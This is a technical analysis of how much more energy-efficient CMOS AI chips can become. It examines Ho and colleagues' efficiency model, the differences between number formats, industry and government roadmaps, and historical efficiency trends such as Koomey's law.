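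**Switches per operation.** The low estimate starts from the 4-bit integer multiplier, which has 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, because a circuit designed as a whole can need fewer transistors than its separate parts. They assume that a tenth of these switch in each operation, which gives 30 switches. The high estimate includes control logic and other overheads, which they estimated from the H100. That chip has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a simple 16-bit multiplier would need. Multiplying 300 by ten and assuming that every transistor switches gives the high estimate of 3,000.

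**Capacitance per length.** The high end of the range is today's value of 2 pF/cm, and the low end assumes a tenfold improvement, which is generous. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator between wires, has a dielectric constant of about 4, so replacing it with a vacuum would cut capacitance only about fourfold. The insulators with lower dielectric constants that chip makers have tried are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, so signals slow down. Spacing the wires further apart also reduces capacitance, but it makes the chip larger, so signals have to travel further.

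**Wire length.** Ho and colleagues estimated the length of wire per switching transistor in the H100 by assuming that all of the chip's 700 W goes into charging wires. At 1 V, with a tenth of the transistors switching per cycle, this gives 240 nm, which is five times the 48 nm spacing between neighbouring transistor gates in a leading process. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. Their high estimate is therefore 190 nm, based on the industry roadmap's gate spacing of 38 nm for 2037. Their low estimate is 2.5 nm, five times the width of the smallest repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

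The estimate of 240 nm could be too high or too low. It attributes all 700 W to the wires, which overstates their length because the transistors use some of that power. But it also assumes a supply of 1 V, which the H100 doesn't use. At 0.7 V, which Ho and colleagues give elsewhere as a typical supply, the same calculation gives 490 nm.

**Wires per operation.** They assume one charged wire for each switched transistor, so this range copies the one for transistors.

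**Voltage.** The high end, 0.6 V, is the roadmap's projection. Ho and colleagues set the low end at 0.1 V, low enough to include the energy optimum of about 0.2 V that Zhai and colleagues found, but high enough to exclude the theoretical minimum of 36 mV. They doubt that complex logic could work at 36 mV, because a transistor's current would change only about fourfold between on and off. They also cite a 2022 article in *Science* that argues for at least 0.5 V in practice: 0.2 V to keep leakage low and 0.3 V to deliver enough current.

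### Why leakage drops out

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their final model. To justify this, they took one paper's estimate of the lowest possible leakage for a FinFET, scaled it to the smallest transistors in their model, and assumed a 0.1 V supply. A chip with 80 billion such transistors would lose 4 to 24 microwatts to leakage.

Ho and colleagues compared leakage power with the power needed to perform 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of the H100's rated 16-bit speed. At 10^16 FLOP/J, switching and wires would use 10 milliwatts, hundreds to thousands of times as much as leakage. Even if leakage per transistor never improved on today's best FinFETs, it would still be about a tenth of the total or less. Leakage becomes comparable to switching and wire power only at 10^19 FLOP/J, the most optimistic case for wires. They add that their conclusion holds only if the supply voltage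 stays high enough.

### From ranges to a central estimate

At the midpoints, transistors use 0.17 aJ × 300, or about 52 aJ, per operation. A 49 nm wire at 0.63 pF/cm has a capacitance of 3.1 attofarads, and charging it to 0.245 V takes 0.18 aJ, so 300 wires use about 55 aJ. Together, transistors and wires use about 107 aJ (1.07 × 10^-16 J) per operation, which corresponds to 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

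Ho and colleagues report about half that, 4.7 × 10^15, because they used a Monte Carlo simulation instead of combining the midpoints. The simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the efficiency, and repeats this many times. They drew every value from a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the results.

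The simulated mean is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates their sum. If a draw puts the wires at ten times their midpoint energy and the transistors at a tenth of theirs, the total is about 560 aJ, five times the midpoint total. The reverse draw gives a similar result. Independent draws from the published ranges give a geometric mean of about 5.3 × 10^15.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from correlations. Ho and colleagues suspected that wire capacitance, wire length and voltage depend on each other in ways they had not modelled, so they used a Gaussian copula, a method for drawing values that tend to be high or low together while each keeps its own range. They drew the strength of the correlation at random between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.375. Since they didn't know which way the inputs were related, they also reversed the link between the copula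 and the input values half the time. They call the method crude and ad hoc, but thought that ignoring correlations would make the estimate overconfident. The method widened the distribution for wires.

Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switched transistor, which implies that N and N_T are the same number, but their reported mean fits a simulation that drew them separately. Using a single draw for both, with no correlations, would have raised the mean to about 7 × 10^15.

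The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. This gives a roughly two-thirds probability that the headroom over the H100 is between about 40- and 1,000-fold, which Ho and colleagues round to 50 to 1,000 in their summary. The two-standard-deviation range is 8- to 5,200-fold.

The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, is wrong. The stated inputs give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Using V instead of V² reproduces both published values, and one passage of the paper writes the formula with V. The error doesn't seem to have affected the main result, since a simulation with V instead of V² would have given about half the reported mean. The leakage comparison also uses the correct value of about 10^19.

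### How the number format changes the ratio

To compare their FP4 estimate with the H100, Ho and colleagues count 16 FP4 operations as one FP16 operation, assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Their estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule then becomes 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12.

The square rule suits a simple integer multiplier. If energy instead grew in proportion to the number of bits, the conversion factor would be 4 and the headroom about 830-fold. The rule also fits floating-point formats less well, because they use some bits for the exponent, and a multiplier only has to add exponents. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, so multiplying two of them involves 121 pairs of bits, compared with 16 for two 4-bit integers. Using that ratio of 7.6 as the conversion factor would put the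 headroom at about 440-fold, before counting the circuits that handle exponents.

The model can be compared directly with chips that have an FP4 mode. The table shows the model's two central values divided by the chips' rated efficiencies, which are based on dense speeds. NVIDIA publishes the speeds of the eight-GPU servers and the figures for the rack versions. Morison and colleagues give the servers' power.

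| Baseline chip | Headroom in FP16 | Headroom in FP4 | FP4 speed relative to FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 207 | no FP4 mode | none |
| B200 in a server, 1,000 W | 130 | 520 | 4 |
| B200 in a rack, 1,200 W | 140 | 560 | 4 |
| B300 in a server, 1,100 W | 140 | 380 | 6 |
| B300 in a rack, 1,400 W | 160 | 440 | 6 |
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 130 | 240 | 8.75 |
| Rubin, 2,300 W | 170 | 310 | 8.75 |

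Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) therefore have headroom of at least 130-fold in FP16 and at least 380-fold in FP4. The two figures differ because real chips do not follow the square rule. At the same power, a B200 performs only four times as many operations in FP4 as in FP16, instead of 16 times as many, so its FP4 mode is four times further from the model's limit than its FP16 mode.

The smaller gain has at least two causes. Moving data takes energy in proportion to the number of bits rather than its square, and some control circuits use the same energy at any precision. NVIDIA also decides how much silicon to give each format. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Rubin's FP4 and FP8 speeds are about 3.5 times those of the rack version of the B200, but its FP16 speed is only about 1.6 times. The FP4 gain comes from 1.4 times as many processor blocks, Tensor Cores twice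 as wide, and a 25% faster clock. As NVIDIA shifts its chips towards low precision, the FP4 headroom shrinks quickly while the FP16 headroom hardly changes.

The estimate can be badly misquoted when the number format is left out. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), a review of chips modelled on the brain, cites Ho and colleagues and a 2019 paper for a CMOS energy floor of about 100 fJ per operation. Ho and colleagues' central value is 0.21 fJ per FP4 operation or 3.4 fJ per FP16 operation, so the quoted floor is too high by a factor of 470 for FP4 and 29 for FP16. The nearest figures in their paper are for present-day hardware, such as 150 fJ for an FP16 operation.

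Rubin already uses only 51 to 66 fJ per FP4 operation at its rated speed. The mistake matters because Katti and colleagues use the supposed floor to argue that further progress will need new devices and materials. They list the H100 at 5.65 TOPS/W, a sparse 8-bit figure equal to 177 fJ per operation, so their floor would allow less than a twofold gain over it.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is memory. Ho and colleagues base L mainly on wires inside the arithmetic unit and treat these as representative of the whole processor. Calibrating the length against the H100's full power accounts for some longer wires, but the model then assumes that every wire shrinks along with the transistors, which isn't true of wires that cross a chip or connect it to external memory.

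If an operation took only 0.21 fJ, even rare memory accesses would use most of the energy. Reading a 4-bit weight from DRAM at today's 5 pJ per bit takes 20 pJ, as much as 94,000 operations at the central estimate. If each weight served 1,000 operations, memory would add 20 fJ to each one, and the efficiency would fall to about 5 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, only four times the rated efficiency of a B300 in a server. Ho and colleagues also ignore the energy of storing data because it is small compared with other uses of energy today, but they put it at 10 fJ per bit in DRAM, almost 50 times their central estimate for a whole operation.

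Neither formula contains time, so a chip could reach the estimated efficiency while running very slowly. If it also had to be fast, leakage would matter again. At the central estimate, a chip as fast as the H100 would use only 3.4 W for switching. 80 billion of today's best FinFETs would leak about 0.004 W at 0.245 V, but to stay fast at such a low supply voltage, they would need a lower threshold voltage. Leakage rises tenfold for every 60 mV drop in threshold, so a 180 mV drop would raise it to about 4 W, more than the switching power.

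**Voltage.** A transistor's switching energy also depends on the voltage, but the model has no formula linking Q_S to V, so some random draws are physically impossible. For example, a switching energy of 0.03 aJ at 0.6 V corresponds to moving less than one electron.

The missing link between supply voltage and transistor energy also makes the result less sensitive to voltage than it should be. Setting the supply to the 0.5 V that the *Science* article recommends would raise the midpoint energy of the wires about fourfold but leave the transistors' energy unchanged. Efficiency at the midpoints would fall from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/J. If transistor energy rose by the same factor as wire energy, efficiency would fall to 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

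The figure of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule is the middle of a distribution for an unknown maximum, although Ho and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on efficiency. They read it as a 50% chance that progress will stop before a roughly 200-fold gain, which leaves a 50% chance that it will go further. A value that the maximum is unlikely to exceed would be much higher, such as 1.2 × 10^17, which is two standard deviations above the mean. The estimate also omits memory and any speed requirement, and including either would lower the whole distribution.

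Ho and colleagues' definition of a CMOS processor includes FinFETs but excludes analog computing, optical links, adiabatic circuits, devices based on electron spin, computing inside the memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon-nanotube wires. The rule on nanomaterials is hard to apply literally because it covers anything with a dimension between 1 and 100 nm. The silicon sheets in the newest transistors are 5 to 7 nm thick, and the model itself assumes much smaller transistors. The rule makes more sense as an exclusion of new materials.

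### Why the result is so much higher than Frank and Edwards's

Frank and Edwards estimated that conventional CMOS could become only about ten times as efficient. In their slides, they used a rough comparison with the brain to put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at about 29 fJ per operation. Ho and colleagues' central value for an 8-bit operation is 0.85 fJ under the square rule.

Splitting both estimates into their parts shows where they disagree. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, it switches about 925 transistors per FP4-equivalent operation, counting one FP16 operation as 16 FP4 operations. Dividing its full 700 W among these switches gives 48 aJ per switch. Ho and colleagues' midpoints are 300 switches per operation and 0.36 aJ per switch, including the wire. The table also splits the energy per switch into voltage and capacitance, assuming a 2022 supply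 voltage of 0.7 V. For Frank and Edwards, it uses the upper end of their range, a 12-fold gain over 2022 transistors.

| Source of the gain | Ho and colleagues (midpoints) | Frank and Edwards (upper end) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower supply voltage | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Less capacitance per switch | 16-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Fewer switches per operation | 3-fold | not covered |
| Total | about 410-fold | 12-fold |

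The simulation reduces the total from 410-fold to 207-fold. The two estimates differ mainly in capacitance. They include the same gain from voltage because 0.245 V happens to be both the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range and the voltage behind Frank and Edwards's upper end.

Frank and Edwards take the dimensions of future transistors from the industry roadmap and count everything a logic node has to charge. More recently, Frank and Edwards (2025) argued in *Industry perspective* that miniaturization alone cannot overcome the limits, because a reliable switch needs a minimum energy difference between on and off. Ho and colleagues start from the energy of an isolated switch near the thermal limit and assume transistors can shrink towards the size of a few atoms.

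At the midpoints of their estimated ranges, a transistor and its wire have a combined capacitance of about 6 attofarads and hold about nine electrons. Thermal noise would be about 26 mV, a tenth of the signal voltage. The node in Frank and Edwards's estimate has a capacitance of about 670 attofarads at the same voltage, holds about 1,000 electrons, and has noise of only 1%. One node drives several transistors, but that explains only part of the hundredfold difference in capacitance.

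The midpoint wire length of 49 nm implies a spacing of about 10 nm between transistor gates, while the roadmap's projection for 2037 is 38 nm. Most of the difference between a tenfold and a 200-fold gain therefore depends on whether transistors can become much smaller than the industry plans and still work reliably.

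## What industry and government roadmaps project

The efficiency gains in published industry and government plans for the next 5 to 20 years range from twofold to a thousandfold. The range is so wide partly because some figures are forecasts, while others are research targets or sales promises.

International teams of engineers write the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) through the IEEE, a professional society. Its device chapter lists the physical and electrical requirements that logic and memory must meet over the next 15 years for chips to keep improving (IRDS, 2024). Its numbers are partly forecasts and partly specifications. They cover how much the industry expects from transistors and wires, but not how efficient a finished AI chip will be.

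Foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, advertise power savings for each new process. These are sales promises, but customers can check them within a few years. The US Department of Energy has a goal of a thousandfold improvement in energy efficiency. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, present this goal as a challenge to researchers and explicitly not as a forecast. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, sets a goal for its own AI systems in *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*. AMD chose the measure and estimates its own progress.

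| Projection | Kind | What it measures | Gain | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDS, 2022 edition | Forecast and specification | Energy to switch one logic node | 2-fold, 2022 to 2037 | 15 years |
| TSMC, 3 nm class to A14 | Sales promise | Power of logic at equal speed | 1.9- to 2-fold, 2023 to 2028 | about 5 years |
| Department of Energy | Research target | Energy per bit, instruction or application | 1,000-fold in 20 years | 2 years |
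| AMD | Company goal | Weighted performance per watt of a rack | 20-fold, 2024 to 2030 | 1.4 years |

### The device roadmap

The latest version of the IRDS is a 2025 update, but Ho et al. and Frank and Edwards used figures from editions up to 2022. The three projections that matter most for energy are that, by 2037, the gate pitch (the spacing between transistor gates) will shrink from about 48 to 38 nm, the supply voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 V, and wire capacitance will stay near 2 picofarads per centimetre.

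These figures allow a rough check on the twofold gain that Frank and Edwards read from the roadmap. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate pitch, the capacitance of each falls by a factor of 1.26. The lower voltage reduces energy by another factor of 1.36, so charging a wire in 2037 takes 1.7 times less energy. Frank and Edwards's figure for a whole logic node, including its transistors, is 2.03.

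Most of that gain should come early. Frank and Edwards report that the energy of a logic signal levels off at about 0.2 fJ around 2030. Voltage is the main reason projected gains differ so much from past ones. Chips once ran at 5 V, as *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* recounts. Lowering the voltage from 5 V to 0.7 V cut switching energy 51-fold for the same capacitance.

The 2022 edition projects that density will improve much faster than energy efficiency, so chips would give off more heat per unit area. By 2037, a given area of chip could perform up to 14.6 times as many switching events per second. Because efficiency would only double, that rate would take about 7 times the power by simple division, or about 8 times by Frank and Edwards's estimate. At 8 times the power, a 700 W GPU would give off 5,600 W from the same area. Keeping the power constant would mean slowing a 3.18 GHz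 clock to 440 MHz. Chip makers could still use the extra transistors for memory or for specialized circuits that are idle most of the time, but they could not run all of them at full speed.

More recent roadmaps look no more favourable. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi plot decades of published transistor data alongside predictions from the 2024 IRDS. They conclude that improvements in speed and energy use have slowed, mainly because of physical limits and stray capacitance and resistance. The Belgian research centre imec expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030, according to a Tom's Hardware report on its 2026 roadmap.

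After that, imec is counting on complementary FETs, which stack the two kinds of CMOS transistor one on top of the other. Stacking mostly saves area. Projections for one such design give about 40% less area but only about 12% less power.

### What foundries promise

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes NVIDIA's and AMD's leading GPUs, advertises that its 2 nm process, N2, uses 25 to 30% less power than its 3 nm process N3E at the same speed. For A14, which it plans to start producing in 2028, it promises up to 30% less power than N2. If A14 achieves the full 30%, the two steps together would reduce power to 49 to 53% of N3E's, a 1.9- to 2-fold gain in efficiency.

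TSMC also offers A16, a relative of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip. TSMC promises that A16 will use 15 to 20% less power than N2P, an improved version of N2. This saving can't be combined with A14's, because TSMC compares A14 with N2, not A16. Chip makers now introduce a new generation roughly every three years, Tom's Hardware reports, so A14's successor would probably arrive around 2031.

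TSMC promises about as large an energy-efficiency gain by 2028 as Frank and Edwards find in the IRDS for the whole period to 2037. The two projections are closer than they look, since most of the IRDS gain also comes before 2030. TSMC also compares chips at equal speed, which lets designers use a faster transistor to lower the voltage and save extra energy, whereas Frank and Edwards use the roadmap's standard voltage for each year.

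Some of the improvement in N2 comes from more uniform transistors, which let a chip run at a lower voltage because they need less of a safety margin. Lammers, in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, cites figures from Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys. Lithography and etching set the width of a FinFET's fin, which varies by about 0.6 nm (one standard deviation). In the newer transistors, the gates wrap around thin silicon sheets that manufacturers grow layer by layer, and the thickness of these sheets varies by less than 0.2 nm.

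An AI chip will rarely get the full advertised energy saving. The saving applies to logic and does little for external memory or links between chips. Designers also tend to give up part of it for higher speed. Rubin's clock, for example, is 25% faster than the previous generation's.

### The Department of Energy's thousandfold goal

The Department of Energy launched its Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) programme in 2022. Its target of a thousandfold gain comes from doubling efficiency every two years for 20 years, which gives a factor of 1,024. Chips kept up that pace for about three decades under Dennard scaling, when each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage. Kaarsberg and Shankar argue that the industry can achieve a thousandfold gain because it has done so before. But they also say that Dennard scaling ended around 2005, so the next thousandfold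 gain would have to come from other sources.

The schedule varies between documents. Mamaluy and colleagues describe the target as 100-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty, which would mean efficiency doubling every 18 months in the first decade and every three years in the second. Kaarsberg and Shankar's table shows a 32-fold gain after ten years and a 100-fold gain after about 13. The U.S. Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge*, which companies and laboratories sign to join the programme, sets a 2040 date for the 1,000-fold gain but does not specify a baseline year or machine.

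The gains are supposed to come from every layer of a computer system, from materials to software:

| Layer | When it should contribute most | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and architectures | Near term | Specialized chips, computing inside memory |
| Packaging | Near term | Stacked chips, optical links |
| Materials and devices | Medium term | Carbon nanotubes, tunnel transistors |
| Algorithms and software | Throughout, especially long term | Lower precision, better parallel code |

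In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it. The current can therefore change tenfold when the gate voltage changes by less than 60 mV, the usual minimum. This would allow a lower supply voltage.

The programme aims to reduce energy per instruction in the near term, energy per bit in the medium term, and energy per application in the long term. Energy per application includes gains that FLOP/J does not measure. For example, an algorithm that needs half as many operations halves the energy per application on the same chip.

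Doubling efficiency every two years would give a 181-fold gain over 15 years. If transistors contribute a factor of 2, based on the IRDS figures, the other layers must contribute a factor of about 90. In Frank and Edwards's comparison of two supercomputers 25 years apart, better architecture improved efficiency by about 24% a year. At that rate, architecture would contribute a factor of 25 in 15 years. Combined with the transistor gain, that makes about 50-fold, and the target is 3.6 times higher. Lower precision could make up the difference for AI, since a B200 performs four times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16. But that gain is available only once, and many AI systems already have part of it.

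Kaarsberg and Shankar list 55 technologies and acknowledge that none would be enough alone. The savings from these technologies cannot simply be multiplied, because many of them reduce the same energy use. The roadmap calls for better models of whole systems to identify which ideas still offer real advantages once engineers combine them with other parts.

Much of the goal also requires moving beyond current digital CMOS with separate memory. Kaarsberg and Shankar expect the step from 100-fold to 1,000-fold to depend on quantum computing and designs inspired by nature. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore weak evidence of how much more efficient CMOS can become, and it is consistent with a much lower estimate for CMOS alone.

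### AMD's twentyfold goal

AMD aims to make its AI systems 20 times as energy-efficient by 2030 as they were in 2024. The baseline is a rack of servers with MI300X GPUs. AMD counts the power of everything in the rack, including processors, memory, network switches, fans and pumps, but not the cooling equipment outside it. It takes most power figures from data sheets and the rest from engineers' estimates.

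Performance is a weighted index of three quantities:

| Quantity | Weight in training | Weight in inference (running a trained model) |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained arithmetic speed | 70% | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 10% | 50% |
| Bandwidth between GPUs | 20% | 15% |

AMD divides the index by the rack's power and gives training and inference equal weight in the final score. Because the index includes bandwidth, the score is more realistic than peak FLOP/J, since real workloads often wait for data. But AMD can also raise the score without making arithmetic more efficient. For example, a tenfold increase in bandwidth between GPUs, with everything else, including power, unchanged, would raise the training index 2.8-fold if AMD uses an ordinary weighted average, or 1.6-fold if it uses a geometric one.

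The score also rises when customers move to lower precision. For 2024, AMD assumes that 93% of training operations and 66% of inference operations use a 16-bit format. For 2026, it assumes that those shares fall to 65% and 15%, and that 40% of inference operations use FP4. If a chip ran FP8 twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and FP4 four times as fast, the change in the mix alone would speed up its arithmetic about 1.2-fold in training and 1.7-fold in inference.

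In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an estimated fourfold gain since 2024, ahead of its target of about threefold. The year before, it had been behind, at 1.7-fold against a target of 1.9-fold. The 2026 figure is for racks with the new MI455X GPU. AMD did not have complete measurements for that chip, so it filled the gaps with modelled data, which it expects to be within 5% of the final results. Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient* stresses that these are estimates, not benchmark results. AMD also updated the index weights in its 2026 financial year, so part of the change may come from the new weights.

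AMD illustrates the goal with a training run of 9.87 × 10^24 operations over two weeks. It calculates that this would take about 570 of its 2024 racks and 9 GWh of electricity, but about two racks and 450 MWh in 2030. The number of racks falls much more than the energy because each rack would use about 14 times as much power, according to TechRadar. Based on AMD's totals, power per rack would rise from about 47 kW to 670 kW.

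In the same example, the 2024 system performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/J. This is a fifth of the H100's rated FP16 efficiency, because AMD counts the whole rack's energy and its GPUs run below their peak speed. The 2030 goal is about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Rubin is already rated higher, at 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J for FP8, though that counts only the chip's energy. AMD could therefore meet much of its goal by using lower precision, keeping its GPUs busier and reducing overheads, even if transistors improve as slowly as the IRDS suggests.

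NVIDIA's marketing claims are harder to relate to chip efficiency. Trellis, a sustainability news site, reports that NVIDIA's latest AI systems are ten times as energy-efficient as the previous generation, but Rubin's rated FP4 efficiency is only 1.4 to 2.3 times Blackwell's. The tenfold figure probably refers to output per joule on a chosen task, which also depends on software, memory and the links between chips.

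### How past projections turned out

In the early 2000s, many engineers expected leakage to use more power than switching once transistors shrank below the 65-nanometre generation. They assumed that threshold voltages would keep falling and that the insulating layer under the gate would keep getting thinner with each generation, as both had before. Chip makers instead largely stopped lowering the threshold and, from 2007, adopted new insulators that reduced leakage through the gate. FinFETs, which entered mass production around 2011, then reduced leakage through the channel. By 2014, leakage accounted for less than 2% of the energy used in one processor.

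The forecast was wrong about leakage, but avoiding leakage also meant that supply voltages largely stopped falling, so efficiency improved more slowly than it would have if they had kept falling. Kaarsberg and Shankar name leakage as a main reason Dennard scaling ended.

Forecasts of the end of miniaturization have tended to be too early. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported on a 2017 IRDS white paper, which predicted that gate pitch, wire pitch and logic cell height would shrink only until 2024. The headline was wrong, since today's 2 nm processes are still CMOS, and imec now expects gate pitch to shrink until 2030. The prediction was closer for on-chip memory, whose cells had virtually stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes by 2024, according to SemiWiki.

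Forecasts of when new transistor types will arrive have been too optimistic. The 2022 IRDS projected stacked transistors for around 2028, and SemiWiki's 2024 forecast projected them for around 2029. On imec's 2026 roadmap, they arrive with the 0.7 nm generation, which Wccftech dates to 2034. The expected date became about six years later between the 2022 and 2026 roadmaps, although these forecasts come from different groups.

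AMD set out to make servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as energy-efficient between 2020 and 2025, and it reports a 38-fold gain. The baseline was a server with its older MI50 GPU, and the final system had four MI355X GPUs and one CPU. AMD measured how fast each system multiplied large matrices and divided that speed by the system's rated power, adjusting for idle time and data-centre overheads. It then weighted the two uses by their projected electricity consumption, which gave AI training 87% of the weight.

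The score rose 3.9-fold in the first year, which accounts for more than a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That year's GPU, the MI100, was AMD's first with dedicated matrix circuits, an improvement AMD cannot repeat. Over the next four years, the score rose an average of 1.8-fold a year. To meet its 2030 goal, AMD needs another fivefold gain in four years, or about 1.5-fold a year. That is slower than its recent pace, but the new goal covers a whole rack and includes memory and network bandwidth, so success on the old measure is only weak evidence that AMD will meet the new goal.

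## What the record of shipped chips shows

Data sheets and benchmark rankings for shipped chips show that energy efficiency has doubled every two to three years since about 2000. That pace may not last, because the two largest sources of gains in the past decade, shorter number formats and instructions that each perform more operations, are nearly exhausted.

### Koomey's law and its slowdown

The best-known trend in computing efficiency is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, or about 76-fold per decade (Koomey 2010). Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* adds that progress was faster in the vacuum-tube era and slower while computers used separate transistors. It also cites the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that the energy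 per computation could in theory fall by a factor of 10^11. Computers had achieved less than five of those eleven orders of magnitude by 2011, and Koomey took the rest as a sign of ample headroom. But conventional CMOS runs into leakage and thermal noise long before it reaches that theoretical limit, so the limit is a poor guide to how much more efficient CMOS can become.

The 1.6-year average also hid a slowdown. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that after 2000, peak efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years, which is about a 14-fold gain per decade. Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower rate almost exactly. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. The slowdown had already lasted about ten years when he published the 1.6-year figure, and it was visible in the same data.

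Supercomputers have kept a similar pace. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar found in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (2024) that the highest efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. They analysed 9,682 computers from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. The ranking uses a benchmark of 64-bit arithmetic, so lower precision did not contribute to this trend.

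Progress on that benchmark has since slowed sharply. Frontier performed 52 billion operations per joule in 2022. The most efficient machine in June 2026, KAIROS in Toulouse, performed 73 billion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is a 1.4-fold gain in four years, whereas doubling every 2.29 years would have given a 3.4-fold gain. The comparison favours KAIROS, because smaller machines tend to be slightly more efficient and Frontier is more than 350 times as fast. A likely reason for the slowdown is that chip makers now design mainly for AI, which doesn't need 64-bit numbers.

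Such a break does not show in a trend line beforehand. Frank and Edwards describe an earlier break, in speed rather than efficiency. The average performance of TOP500 machines grew about 460-fold per decade until 2013, when growth slowed to about 28-fold per decade. They suggest that the slowdown was a delayed effect of processor clock speeds levelling off around 2005. For several years designers found other ways to make supercomputers faster, and performance kept growing at the same rate until they ran out of such improvements.

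### The trend for AI chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used data sheets to compare AI chips released since 2010. Across 43 chips, peak energy efficiency in the 32-bit format FP32 doubled every 3.0 years, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.3 years. But FP32 efficiency is a poor guide to recent AI chips because they do most of their work at lower precision in dedicated matrix circuits.

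Forecasters usually quote the figure from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The figure covers only leading chips, whose efficiency doubled about every two years. Epoch AI reports FP16 records of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J for the H100 and 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J for Meta's MTIA chip.

A later overview makes the rate less certain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the figure of 40% a year but equates it with doubling every 2.7 years. The two are inconsistent, since 40% a year means doubling every 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years means 29% a year. The overview's example supports the lower rate. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 29-fold at 40% a year but only 13-fold at 29%.

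| Source | What it covers | Time to double | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey | Computers since the 1940s | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Koomey | Computers after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Prieto and colleagues | Supercomputers, 64-bit, 2008 to 2023 | 2.3 years | 21-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, FP32 | 3.0 years | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | about 2 years | about 30-fold |

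How fast the newest chips have improved depends on which number formats one compares, so they fit no single trend. The next table uses the rated efficiencies of the H100 (2022) and Rubin (2026). Each range reflects uncertainty about Rubin's power draw.

| Formats compared | Gain from H100 to Rubin | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 5 to 12% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7- to 3.4-fold | 28 to 36% |
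| Lowest format of each (FP8 and FP4) | 5- to 7-fold | 50 to 60% |
| FP16 on H100, FP4 on Rubin | 11- to 14-fold | 80 to 90% |

A gain of 40% a year would have given 3.8-fold over the same period. At FP16 the trend has therefore broken, and Rubin is no more efficient than the B200. At FP8 the trend has slowed a little, and if all operations are counted alike, it has sped up. None of the rows is a neutral measure of the hardware, because NVIDIA has moved chip area from 16-bit circuits to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, which lowers the FP16 figure and raises the others.

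Using lower-precision numbers can look like a hardware improvement even when the hardware is the same. One supercomputer benchmark lets machines do some of their arithmetic at lower precision. IT-Online reports that El Capitan, the top machine on that benchmark, ran 9.2 times as fast there as on the standard 64-bit benchmark. For SoftBank's CHIE-4, the ratio was 24.4. At an improvement rate of 40% a year, a 9.2-fold gain would take more than six years.

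Data sheets also don't show whether memory can supply data as fast as the chip can process it. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, memory bandwidth doubled only every four years while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3, so peak FLOP/J probably overstated progress on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. The bias may have reversed more recently. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and links between chips, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include newly installed chips, so neither measures the gain per joule.

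### Transistors and architecture

Frank and Edwards compared the energy efficiency of the supercomputers ASCI Red and Frontier. They attribute about a 200-fold gain over 25 years to better transistors and about the same gain to better architecture, which uses those transistors more efficiently. Each gain works out to roughly 24% a year. Both machines ran the same 64-bit benchmark, so none of the architecture gain came from shorter number formats.

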